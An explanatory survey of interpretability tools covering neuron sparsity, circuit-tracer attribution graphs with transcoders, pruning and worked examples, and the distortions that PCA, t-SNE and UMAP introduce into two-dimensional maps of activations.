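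The result about sparsity may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models needed on each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, which doesn't use experts, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed per token still rose about twentyfold, so a complete account of one prediction becomes longer as models grow.

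Neurons and SAEs may also suit different places in the model. Linsefors argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) that the residual stream needs compression much more than MLP neurons do, and that superposition in both would cause too much interference. On that view, reading neurons directly would work inside an MLP block, but the residual stream would still need a dictionary. In practical tests reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

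## circuit-tracer and the drawing of attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows what activated a feature on a particular prompt and what the feature then affected. A feature page leaves out both, so it can't explain a particular answer. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. The number on each edge measures how strongly one node contributes to another.

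In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method and applied it to a small research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, neither of which outsiders can download. Two months later, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme, released circuit-tracer, an open-source version for models with public weights. Anthropic announced it, along with a browser version on Neuronpedia, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

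### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoders are awkward for tracing circuits through MLP blocks. If one autoencoder describes a block's input and another describes its output, a feature in the first affects a feature in the second through thousands of neurons, each with its own non-linearity, so the strength of the link varies with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, identifies this as the main obstacle.

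A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder equations as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output, so it can replace the whole block. When transcoders replace the MLP blocks and the attention weights are fixed, features in different layers connect only through additions and matrix multiplications.

A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one block. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones, which makes the graphs simpler. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

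Merging can also hide real interactions between features. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph cannot represent. Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimated 210 hours on an H100 GPU for one with two million features for Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 hours for one with five million features for Gemma 2 9B.

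### From one run to a graph

circuit-tracer builds a graph in four steps:

1. It replaces each MLP block's output with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term, which is the true output minus the prediction. The sum equals the true output, so the model's answer stays the same.
2. It freezes the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation layers at their values from this run. Each feature's value before its activation function is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
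3. Starting from the likeliest next tokens, it runs one backward pass per target, which gives the direct effect of every earlier node on that target. It then does the same for the features that matter most to the output.
4. It prunes the graph.

The analyst then groups similar features into what Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes, names each group, and tests the result by changing those features in the original model.

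With per-layer transcoders, the weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

```
edge = a_s · (d_s · J · e_t)
```

Here a_s is the source's activation and d_s is its decoder direction. The direction the target responds to is e_t, which is the encoder vector if the target is a feature, or the logit's column of the unembedding matrix minus the average column if the target is a logit. The matrix J adds up all the routes from source to target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

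Take a residual stream with two numbers. A "Texas" feature at the token "Dallas" has an activation of 2 and the decoder direction (1, 0.5), and the direction for the logit "Austin" is (1, 2). The only route is a head that gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.6 at the final token and whose matrices swap the two numbers. With a normalisation divisor of 1, the calculation is:

```
(1, 0.5)  → swap →  (0.5, 1)  → times 0.6 →  (0.3, 0.6)
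(0.3, 0.6) · (1, 2) = 1.5
edge = 2 × 1.5 = 3
```

The "Texas" feature adds 3 to the logit for "Austin".

To see how pruning works, put this edge into a graph with four nodes: the token "Dallas", the "Texas" feature, a "sports teams" feature that slightly lowers the logit, and the logit itself. The software takes the absolute value of each weight and divides it by the total flowing into the same target:

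| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" → Texas | 2 | 1 |
| "Dallas" → sports teams | 1 | 1 |
| Texas → "Austin" | 3 | 0.75 |
| sports teams → "Austin" | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| "Dallas" → "Austin" | 0.5 | 0.125 |

To calculate a node's influence, circuit-tracer multiplies the shares along each path from the node to the logit, then adds up the results. "Texas" has an influence of 0.75 and "sports teams" 0.125. The token has three paths, so its influence is 0.75 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1. By default, circuit-tracer keeps the smallest set of top nodes that makes up at least 80% of the total influence, which is 1.875 here. The token alone accounts for 53%, and the token and "Texas" together for 93%, so circuit-tracer removes "sports teams" and its two edges. A second pass prunes the remaining edges in a similar way, with a threshold of 98%.

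For a large graph, the software writes the shares as a matrix A and sums all the paths at once:

```
A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I
```

Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. On a prompt about a made-up acronym, the 80% threshold left 55 nodes, and the 95% threshold left 236. Ameisen and colleagues also measured completeness, the share of the important nodes' input that the graph accounts for. It was 0.87 for the larger graph but only 0.70 for the smaller one, which fits comfortably on a screen.

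### Four panes and the Dallas prompt

The following code draws a graph for Gemma 2 2B with cross-layer transcoders, then sets one feature to a chosen value:

```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute

prompt = "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is"
model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "mntss/clt-gemma-2-2b-2.5M")
graph = attribute(model=model, prompt=prompt)

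# layer 8, position 3, feature 3829, new value 5.0
logits, features = model.feature_intervention(prompt, [(8, 3, 3829, 5.0)])
```

The interface has four panes. The first shows the whole graph, with a control for how strongly to prune it. When the user clicks a node, the second pane lists the nodes that affect it most and those it affects most. The third pane is a small version of a feature page, with a field for the user's own label. In the fourth, users collect the nodes they consider important, group them and see the edges between the groups. The page's URL stores all of this, so users can share their analysis by sending the link.

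Hanna and colleagues used the Dallas prompt to check a result from Claude 3.5 Haiku on Gemma, a much smaller model. Gemma could answer "Austin" by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised a direct link between the two cities. The graph contained a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". When "Oakland" replaced "Dallas" in the prompt, the new graph contained California features.

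They then ran the Dallas prompt again, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to 10 times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. (The chart showing these figures words the prompt slightly differently, as "The state containing Dallas has its capital in".) The rise of "Sacramento", the city predicted from the graphs, is much better evidence that Gemma uses a representation of the state than a drop in "Austin" alone, which could have meant only that the intervention had damaged the model.

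The strength of the intervention calls for some caution, because setting the Texas features to zero should be enough if they carried the whole effect. Ameisen and colleagues also often needed negative multiples, which they attribute to features that capture only part of a mechanism. They add that an intervention with attention frozen is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because both come from the same fixed weights. The informative results are the effects further along, such as the change in the final answer.

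A second path can also exist alongside the one being tested. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Haiku had both a path from Dallas to Austin through Texas and a direct one.

### Model sizes and memory

Hanna and colleagues tested circuit-tracer on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B, which a free Google Colab machine provides, and up to 40 GB for larger models. The transcoders are often much bigger than the model. Those for Qwen3 14B have 163,840 features in each of 40 layers and about 67 billion weights in total, more than four times as many as the model. circuit-tracer therefore leaves the decoders on disk and loads them on demand.

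The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, so the software limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes by default. The software starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they cover 95% of the probability. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports that a graph takes a few seconds for Qwen3 0.6B and a minute or two for the 14B model. The paper suggests 3 TB of disk space for a study of the whole model family.

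The README for version 0.5.0 of Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer also lists transcoders for gpt-oss-20B and for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, though this doesn't show that the library has been tested at that size. Gemma 3 requires the nnsight backend, which is slower and still experimental. The default backend builds on HookedTransformer, a TransformerLens class that its maintainers plan to remove.

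### Why attention looked there

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published cases from that quarter, and even in those cases they explain only a small part of what the model does.

Frozen attention is one common reason attribution graphs fail. In the worked example, the weight of 0.6 on "Dallas" was given, but sometimes the main thing to explain is how the model computed that weight. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph linked the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but didn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" the first time. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the option marked B without showing how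 the model identified 1945 as correct.

In principle, an attention score can be split up in the same way as a logit. If the states at two positions are sums of features, with activations a_i on the query side and b_j on the key side, the score is a sum over pairs:

```
score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i · b_j · (d_i · W_QK · d_j)
```

W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. If about a hundred features are active at each position, a single attention score has about 10,000 terms, and the model computes a score for every head and every pair of tokens.

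The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University makes this manageable by replacing the attention layers as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Lorsa, an auxiliary layer with thousands of small heads, only a few of them active at a time. Each head writes to the residual stream in one direction, so it can have a page of examples like any other feature. A graph that uses both transcoders and Lorsa comes from what the team calls a Complete Replacement Model.

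According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can draw these graphs for Qwen3 1.7B in the browser. Triangles stand for Lorsa heads, and selecting one lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention. This addresses the "Aunt Sally" problem. But Lorsa only approximates the original attention, so it adds its own error to that of the transcoders.

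*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) trains the model itself to attend to fewer tokens while keeping its performance. In a four-layer toy model that adds two-digit numbers, this made the circuit readable from the attention patterns. Explanations found this way apply to the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

### Error nodes

The error terms from the first step appear in the graph as nodes with outputs but no inputs. They keep the arithmetic exact, but a path traced back to one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, disguising the key words with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but they couldn't trace the refusal back to its origin because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Researchers from five organisations found the same problem in many graphs for open models, in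 a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer research model completes with "telephone".

Another check is to drop the error terms and run the model on transcoders alone. The research model then predicted the same next token as before on half of the test prompts, which excluded any that were easy for it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for Qwen3 0.6B, the replacement model's top token matched the original's 98.7% of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the result depends heavily on the prompts, and a replacement model that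 keeps its error terms matches the original by construction.

High agreement doesn't guarantee an informative graph either. Mao and colleagues studied a memory system in which a model extracts facts from conversations, decides whether to add, update or delete stored facts, and answers questions from them. They drew 200 graphs for each operation, picked the ten features that recurred most often, and compared the effect of switching them off with that of switching off random features in the same layers. In Qwen3 0.6B, the difference in the probability of the model's output was 0.259 for decisions about stored facts, but only 0.004 for extraction and 0.012 for answering. The model still answered 34% of the questions correctly, so it must have relied on something other than the features that stood out in the graphs.

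The replacement may also produce matching outputs through a different computation from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72. In a broader test, changes to the activations had similar effects in the model and its replacement one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The effects became less similar over further layers, so short paths through a graph are more reliable than long ones.

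### One prompt and one analyst

An attribution graph explains one next token on one prompt. The joint report compares it to an execution trace, which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not how it adds in general. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition contain separate features for combinations such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". These features act as a lookup table, which a transcoder can use to reproduce the right outputs without preserving the geometry the model may use to compute them.

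Attribution graphs also leave out features that stayed inactive, even if their inactivity decided the answer. In Haiku, the name of a well-known person suppresses features for declining to answer. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. A graph for the Jordan prompt alone would not have included them.

The names and groups depend on the analyst. Ameisen and colleagues first used example texts to label a feature "sums that end in 5", when it was actually for "6 plus 9". They corrected the label after plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, a check that isn't possible for a concept like refusal. Grouping is hard to avoid because features are often narrower than the concept of interest. In a set of 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active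 on every prompt. The team tried to group features automatically by their decoder vectors and by their connections in the graph, but neither method covered all the cases they needed.

Probe prompting automates more of this work by running short test prompts about the relevant concepts and grouping features that respond similarly. This makes the grouping repeatable, but features that respond alike can still affect the output differently, so the groups need the same intervention tests as handmade ones.

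circuit-tracer also depends on someone else having trained the transcoders. CLT-Forge, a library from 2026, covers that stage for cross-layer transcoders and also displays the resulting graphs. The demands are considerable. According to the joint report, saving the activations of all layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model for a billion tokens takes over 130 TB. Most researchers therefore keep a smaller buffer and refill it during training.

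### Planning in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen avoided several of these problems by using graphs to form a hypothesis and then testing it on hundreds of prompts. They asked whether Qwen3 models plan ahead. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" has apparently selected "accountant" before writing the article. They counted this as planning only if an internal representation caused both the later word and the model's choice of earlier words that fit it.

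Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions, 105 of which required "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14B model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The 14B model's graphs contained features for "accountant" that fed into features for saying "a" or "an". To avoid relying on their own judgement, Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as representing the planned word if it was active on the last token and either promoted that word or had it in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most.

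Switching these features off made correct "an" answers less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had wrongly chosen "a", and multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because the models choose "a" by default. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all other features so that the "accountant" features could act only directly on the output. The "accountant" features therefore acted largely through the intermediate step in the graph. The 4B and 8B models had the same kind of features but activated far fewer of them on the "an" cases they got wrong.

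Rhyming couplets showed less planning. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another couplet. In the larger models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But with the steering still on, the models produced the new rhyme as often after the original wording as after the wording they had written under steering, so the words leading up to the rhyme didn't make it easier to reach. By contrast, in about half of the poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues had found features for the planned rhyme word in Claude 3.5 Haiku before the second line began.

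## PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, and what a two-dimensional map distorts

A two-dimensional map can compare thousands of activations at once, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt. But each activation contains 768 or more numbers, and every method for reducing them to two loses information. PCA projects the data onto a flat plane, which tends to preserve the broad layout, while t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours in the original data. Much of the evidence on how these methods fail comes from statistics and from biology, where researchers use them to plot the gene activity of single cells.

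### PCA and its high-variance coordinates

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. If X holds one activation per row, with the mean of each column subtracted, the calculation is

```
C = XᵀX / n           (covariance matrix)
C·v_k = λ_k·v_k       (λ_k is the variance along direction v_k, and λ_1 is the largest)
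dot = (x·v_1, x·v_2)
```

Suppose the data have two coordinates, each with variance 5, and their covariance is 3. The variance is 8 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 2 at right angles to it, so the first principal component keeps 80% of the total variance.

In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) write that no other linear projection to the same number of dimensions keeps more variance than PCA. Even so, PCA may keep little of it. They used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two components contained 6.6% of the variance, compared with nearly 50% for two single-cell datasets. The PCA plot of the Wikipedia data was a blur, whereas t-SNE and UMAP produced clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics. Dots that overlap in a two-dimensional PCA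 plot may be far apart along the third component.

Variance also depends on scale. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million. If 767 of 768 coordinates have a variance of 1 and the other has a standard deviation of 50, that one contributes 2,500 of the total variance of 3,267, or 77%. The first component then points almost exactly along it, so one of the plot's two axes shows little else. Belrose and colleagues found a few coordinates with extreme values in some transformer layers when they developed the tuned lens. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation prevents such coordinates from dominating, but a coordinate that contains only noise then counts as much as any other.

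### Arches from random walks

PCA can also draw a tidy curve from data that have no pattern. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes a random step at each moment, in a space with many more dimensions than there are steps. For a long walk of n steps, they proved that component k at step t, and its share of the variance, approach

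```
coordinate ∝ (1/k) · cos(πkt/n)
share      = 6 / (π²k²)
```

PCA places step t of an n-step random walk in high dimensions at first coordinate u = cos(πt/n) and second coordinate cos(2πt/n)/2, which equals u² − 1/2, so the plot is a parabola. The walk starts at (1, 0.5), reaches (0, −0.5) halfway through and ends at (−1, 0.5), so it appears to change course in the middle, although every step was random. The two components account for 61% and 15% of the variance, so a high share of explained variance doesn't rule out this artefact. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

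A token's path through a transformer has a similar form, because each layer adds a vector to the residual stream and there are far fewer layers than dimensions. The layers' updates aren't random, but an arch in a plot of that path still isn't evidence that the model changes direction halfway. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) gives the same warning about PCA plots of a transformer at successive stages of training. It treats the turning points in its own plots as meaningful only because the model's loss on unfamiliar inputs followed the same trend.

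PCA similarly produces oscillating components from brain recordings that merely change smoothly or differ by a shift in time, according to a finding by Shinn that Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*.

Some arches do reflect a real order. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They used multidimensional scaling, which places points so that the distances between them match a given table, and reduced the influence of large distances. Each party formed a horseshoe, and PCA gave a similar picture. They showed that legislators spaced evenly on a straight line from left to right would also produce a horseshoe under this method. The order of points along the curve can therefore be informative even when the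 method produces the bend.

### t-SNE in full

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, doesn't project the data. It turns distances into affinities, which express how likely two points are to be neighbours, and moves the dots until the affinities in the map resemble those in the data. With x for the data points and y for the dots, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give the definitions as

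```
p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)
P_ij   = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n
Q_ij   = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹
loss   = KL(P‖Q) = Σ_{i≠j} P_ij · log(P_ij / Q_ij)
```

The first line centres a Gaussian, or bell curve, on each point. t-SNE chooses each curve's width σ_i so that the entropy of p(·|i), in bits, equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity, a setting that is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. Points in dense regions get narrow curves and points in sparse regions get wide ones, so the size of a cluster in the map is a poor guide to its spread in the data.

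Four points form two pairs, A with B and C with D. The squared distance is 1 within a pair and 4 between pairs. If 2σ² = 1, the exponentials for A are 0.368 with B and 0.018 with each of C and D. Dividing by their sum gives A an affinity of 0.91 for B and 0.045 for each of the others, a perplexity of about 1.4.

Affinities within a pair are about 20 times as large as those between pairs. Q reproduces this ratio exactly if the map places A on top of B and C on top of D, with the two positions 4.37 apart, because 1 + 4.37² is about 20. The loss is then zero, so the map is perfect by t-SNE's standard. Yet it shows only two widely separated points, even though the original distances differ only by a factor of two.

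The gap in the map is so wide because Q uses Student's t-distribution, which falls off more slowly with distance than a Gaussian. If the map also used a Gaussian, the points would be only 1.73 apart. The slower decline addresses the crowding problem, which is that a plane has too little room around each point for all the points that were moderately far from it in the data.

t-SNE's loss, the KL divergence, penalises separating neighbours much more than placing distant points together. If a pair has similarity P = 0.2 in the original space and Q = 0.02 in the map, the map has separated neighbours, and the pair adds 0.46 to the loss. If the values are reversed, the map has put distant points together, and the pair contributes −0.05, although the total loss can't fall below zero.

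The software moves the dots by gradient descent. During an opening phase called early exaggeration, it strengthens the attraction between them so that groups can form. The descent usually ends in a local minimum, which may not be the best possible map.

### UMAP's pulls and pushes

UMAP, short for uniform manifold approximation and projection, starts from a graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbours. As described by Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, the links have the weights

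```
w(i→j) = exp(−(distance from i to j − distance from i to its nearest neighbour) / σ_i)
w_ij   = w(i→j) + w(j→i) − w(i→j)·w(j→i)
```

UMAP always gives a point's nearest neighbour a weight of 1, and sets σ_i so that the point's k weights add up to log₂(k). If the weight from i to j is 0.5 and the weight from j to i is 0.4, the link between them has a weight of 0.7.

UMAP then repeatedly samples a link, choosing heavier links more often, and pulls its two dots closer together. After each pull, it picks a few random points and pushes one of the two dots away from them. This avoids calculating the repulsion between every pair of points, which would mean about 50 million pairs for 10,000 points.

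`n_neighbors` is k. A small value emphasises fine detail and can break a continuous structure into pieces, while a large one gives more weight to the broad layout. `min_dist` controls how tightly the dots can pack, without changing the graph. It does this by determining a and b in the formula for similarity in the map, 1/(1 + a·d^(2b)), where d is the distance between two dots. (With a = b = 1, this is t-SNE's formula before normalisation.) Tight clumps may therefore reflect a low `min_dist` as much as the data.

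Damrich and Hamprecht found that sampling makes UMAP minimise a different loss from the published one. In the published loss, the repulsion between two unlinked points has a weight of 1. The actual weight is about m·log₂(k)/n, where n is the number of data points, k is the number of nearest neighbours, and m is the number of random points sampled each time UMAP pulls two linked points together. For 10,000 points, k = 16 and m = 5, the weight is 0.002, so the repulsion is 500 times weaker than in the published loss.

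In one test, UMAP received 1,000 points from a flat ring, already two-dimensional, with their original positions as the starting layout. It still shrank the width of the ring almost to a line. In data from the roundworm *C. elegans*, one group of cells had clear two-dimensional spread under PCA but became nearly a line under UMAP. Thin strands in a UMAP plot may therefore be a product of the method. Inverting the link weights in the worm data hardly changed the map, which suggests that the map depends mainly on which points are neighbours and very little on how close they are.

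De Bodt and colleagues place t-SNE and UMAP on one spectrum, with UMAP's stronger attraction producing more compact clusters.

### Speed, repeatability and new points

| | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Exact, in one step | Gradual, with approximate repulsion in fast versions | Gradual, with sampled repulsion |
| Same map on a second run | Yes, apart from mirror images | Only with the same starting layout and settings | Only with the same starting layout, settings and random seed |
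| New points | Same projection | No built-in rule | Can place them, but may force them into the old pattern |

PCA is usually the fastest, since for activations of width 768 the main task is to decompose a 768 × 768 matrix. UMAP's sampling once gave it a clear speed advantage over t-SNE, but de Bodt and colleagues report that modern versions of t-SNE easily handle tens of millions of points. Speed now depends at least as much on software and hardware as on which of the two methods is used.

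The starting layout affects how much broad structure a map captures, as well as its repeatability. Damrich and Hamprecht cite work by Kobak and Linderman, who attributed UMAP's reputation for a better overall layout to its more informative starting layout. t-SNE also captured more of the broad structure when it started from a similar layout.

t-SNE and UMAP optimise the positions of the points they are given and don't learn a formula for placing new ones. Some variants train a neural network to supply one. UMAP can also place new points on an existing map, but when Chari and Pachter (*The specious art of single-cell genomics*, 2023) placed uniformly distributed random points on a map of single cells, the points took on a structure like that of the cells. A researcher who adds new activations to an old map could therefore wrongly conclude that the two sets are alike.

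### One map from many datasets

Tight, widely spaced clusters in a t-SNE map look like evidence of strong separation in the data. Bergam and colleagues proved that they aren't. To measure separation, they used the silhouette score, which for each point is

```
s = (b − a) / max(a, b)
```

Here a is the point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A dataset's score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 for tight clusters that are far apart, around 0 if there is no separation, and negative if points tend to be closer to another cluster than to their own.

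The proof relies on the fact that adding the same number to every squared distance leaves the affinities unchanged. For the four points above, adding 100 gives A's affinity for B as

```
exp(−101) / (exp(−101) + 2·exp(−104)) = exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + 2·exp(−4)) = 0.91
```

The factor exp(−100) cancels, just as a constant added to every logit cancels in softmax. Everything else about the clusters has changed:

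| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances, within and between pairs | 1 and 4 | 101 and 104 |
| Distances, within and between pairs | 1 and 2 | 10.05 and 10.20 |
| Ratio of the distances | 2 | 1.015 |
| Silhouette score | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| A's affinity for B | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Both datasets have the same P, so t-SNE minimises the same loss for both and can produce the same maps. One of those maps is the pair of specks, which has a perfect silhouette score of 1. Points with the new distances always exist, though they may need up to one fewer dimension than the number of points. Bergam and colleagues used this to build an "impostor" of a real dataset of 2,638 cells. The maps of the two datasets were almost indistinguishable, although the clusters were much less separated in the impostor data. The impostor kept the original ranking of distances, so each cell had the same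 nearest neighbours in the same order.

Shrinking a dataset and then adding a constant to its squared distances makes all the points nearly equidistant without changing the t-SNE map. Any map that t-SNE can produce therefore also comes from some dataset of nearly equidistant points, and two such datasets can be almost identical but have completely different maps. Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by at most 1% and got very different maps. They chose these changes deliberately, and random ones would be unlikely to produce a particular map. But distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so small differences can have a large influence on real maps too.

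Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE, for example to reduce the data to 50 dimensions. The invariance is then no longer exact, but Bergam and colleagues still found inputs with similar maps and very different silhouette scores.

### Added points and outliers

A single extra point can also destroy the clusters in a map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared. In a PCA plot, the extra point simply appeared in the middle.

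This happens because, in high dimensions, the mean can be closer to every point than any other point is. If 400 points are all at distance 1 from each other, their mean is only about 0.71 from each. A point added there becomes the nearest neighbour of every other point and reduces the affinity within the real clusters. Bergam and colleagues proved that at perplexity 1, an added point can make t-SNE's loss identical for a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 and one with a score of 0. For ordinary perplexities, the evidence is experimental. In a set of 2,225 BBC news articles, represented as language-model vectors, adding 220 such points halved the map's silhouette score.

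t-SNE hides outliers, the points far from all the others. Bergam and colleagues measured an outlier by the gap between it and the rest of the data, divided by the diameter of the rest. They proved that this ratio can't exceed about 3.27 in a t-SNE map with many points, however extreme the outlier is in the original data. In practice it was seldom above 0.2. This happens because t-SNE normalises p(j|i) so that every point's affinities add up to 1, even if its nearest neighbour is a thousand times farther away than usual. t-SNE therefore has to place the outlier near other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the ordinary ones, while PCA kept most of them apart.

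UMAP had similar faults in less formal tests. It produced nearly the same clusters for the impostor dataset as for the real cells, though in different positions, and it was just as unstable as t-SNE on nearly equidistant points. Adding one point disrupted the map less than in t-SNE, but UMAP tended to place outliers deep inside clusters.

### A limit on every method

The same three researchers also asked whether a better method could avoid such errors. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, represent a dataset as a graph whose edges join neighbours. A map preserves the graph if, for some radius r,

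```
neighbours:      distance < r
non-neighbours:  distance ≥ α·r
```

At α = 1, a reader could recover the whole graph from the map. Smaller values allow some overlap between neighbours and non-neighbours.

The difficulty can come from a hub, a point with many neighbours that aren't neighbours of each other. At α = 1, these neighbours must all lie within r of the hub but at least r from one another. Only five dots fit this way on a plane, so a hub with six such neighbours has no correct map in two dimensions.

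For α between 0 and 2 and n above 82, the main theorem states that all but a fraction 2^(−n/5) of the possible graphs on n points need a dimension of at least

```
(log n − 2·log 2) / (2·log(8/α))
```

This bound grows without limit, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough for most large graphs. It holds for any method, in curved or flat spaces, but it grows slowly. At α = 1 and 10,000 points, the formula gives 1.9, while the plane counts as 3 on the theorem's scale. The theorem therefore rules out a plane only for more than about a million points. A separate, much stronger result for Euclidean space shows that at α = 1, nearly all graphs need at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions, or 666 for 10,000 points.

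A result that holds for nearly all graphs need not hold for nearly all real datasets. In a typical graph from the theorem, each point is a neighbour of about half the others. If every point instead has the same small number of neighbours, k, the number of dimensions needed is at most proportional to k² log n, where n is the number of points, although most of these graphs still need more dimensions as n grows. Paths, rings and groups in which all points are neighbours are easy to draw. Clustered data is usually still difficult, because the points inside each cluster have both neighbours and non-neighbours there. Snoeck and colleagues point out that their results concern local neighbourhoods, so a map can get many of these wrong and still show the clusters correctly.

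### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists have argued about how much these distortions matter in practice. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest in t-SNE and UMAP maps. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, about 14 of the 30 neighbours are the same. The maps also distorted the relations between cell types. Rankings of the types by their distance from each other had correlations of 0.4 or less with those in the full data.

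Distortions in a two-dimensional map can affect the conclusions people draw from it. Chari and Pachter tested two methods for merging cell data from different laboratories. Both methods mixed the cells to a similar degree in the full data, but in the UMAP plots one appeared to have mixed them well and the other hardly at all. They concluded that two-dimensional maps are counterproductive even for exploring data.

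To show how arbitrary the maps are, Chari and Pachter also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. On two measures of distance preservation, this map did as well as or better than t-SNE and UMAP. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected to the measures. They checked how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the map were of the same type. The figure was over 90% for t-SNE and UMAP, and under 62% for both PCA and the elephant. Because the cell types came from clustering, which could have favoured some methods, they repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

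Both sides' figures can be right. Lause and colleagues found that every map kept fewer than 40% of a cell's exact neighbours, but that the replacements usually came from the same part of the data. A t-SNE map is therefore a poor guide to a cell's nearest neighbours but a much better guide to its group.

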